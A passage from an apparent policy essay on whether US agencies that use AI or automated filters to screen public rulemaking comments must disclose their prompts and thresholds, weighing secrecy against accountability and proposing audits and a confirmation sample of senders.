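US agencies may have to disclose such a method. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, quotes the legal principle that an agency using a computer model "must explain the assumptions and methodology used in preparing the model". Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI on a proposed rule and, if so, which prompts it used, what the model produced and how staff checked the output. Ascher accepts that the law may not require disclosure of every use. Skerry notes that an agency might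 also have to explain in court how it designed and prompted an AI tool. A filter that determines which comments count seems a strong candidate for both disclosure and explanation in court.

As a compromise, the agency could publish the kinds of checks it ran, the number of comments each one flagged on each side, the results of its seeded test, and the outcome with the flagged comments restored. It could show the exact thresholds to an independent auditor or a court in confidence, and publish them once it has replaced the filter.

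Keeping the rule secret protects the filter, but a resident whose comment the agency has flagged can't show that the rule was wrong if she doesn't know it. The public has to trust the auditor, and an official who wanted to remove inconvenient opinions could use the need for secrecy as an excuse. Publishing the counts for each side would expose a crude attempt, but perhaps not a subtle one. The agency can limit the harm to individuals by notifying everyone whose comment it flags and restoring any comment the sender confirms.

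A confirmation sample largely avoids this conflict. An agency can publish the entire procedure, including how it draws the names and what the letter asks, as long as it draws them after comments close. A sender who has read the procedure still can't tell which of the people named will get a letter, and can't answer a letter that goes to somebody else's home.
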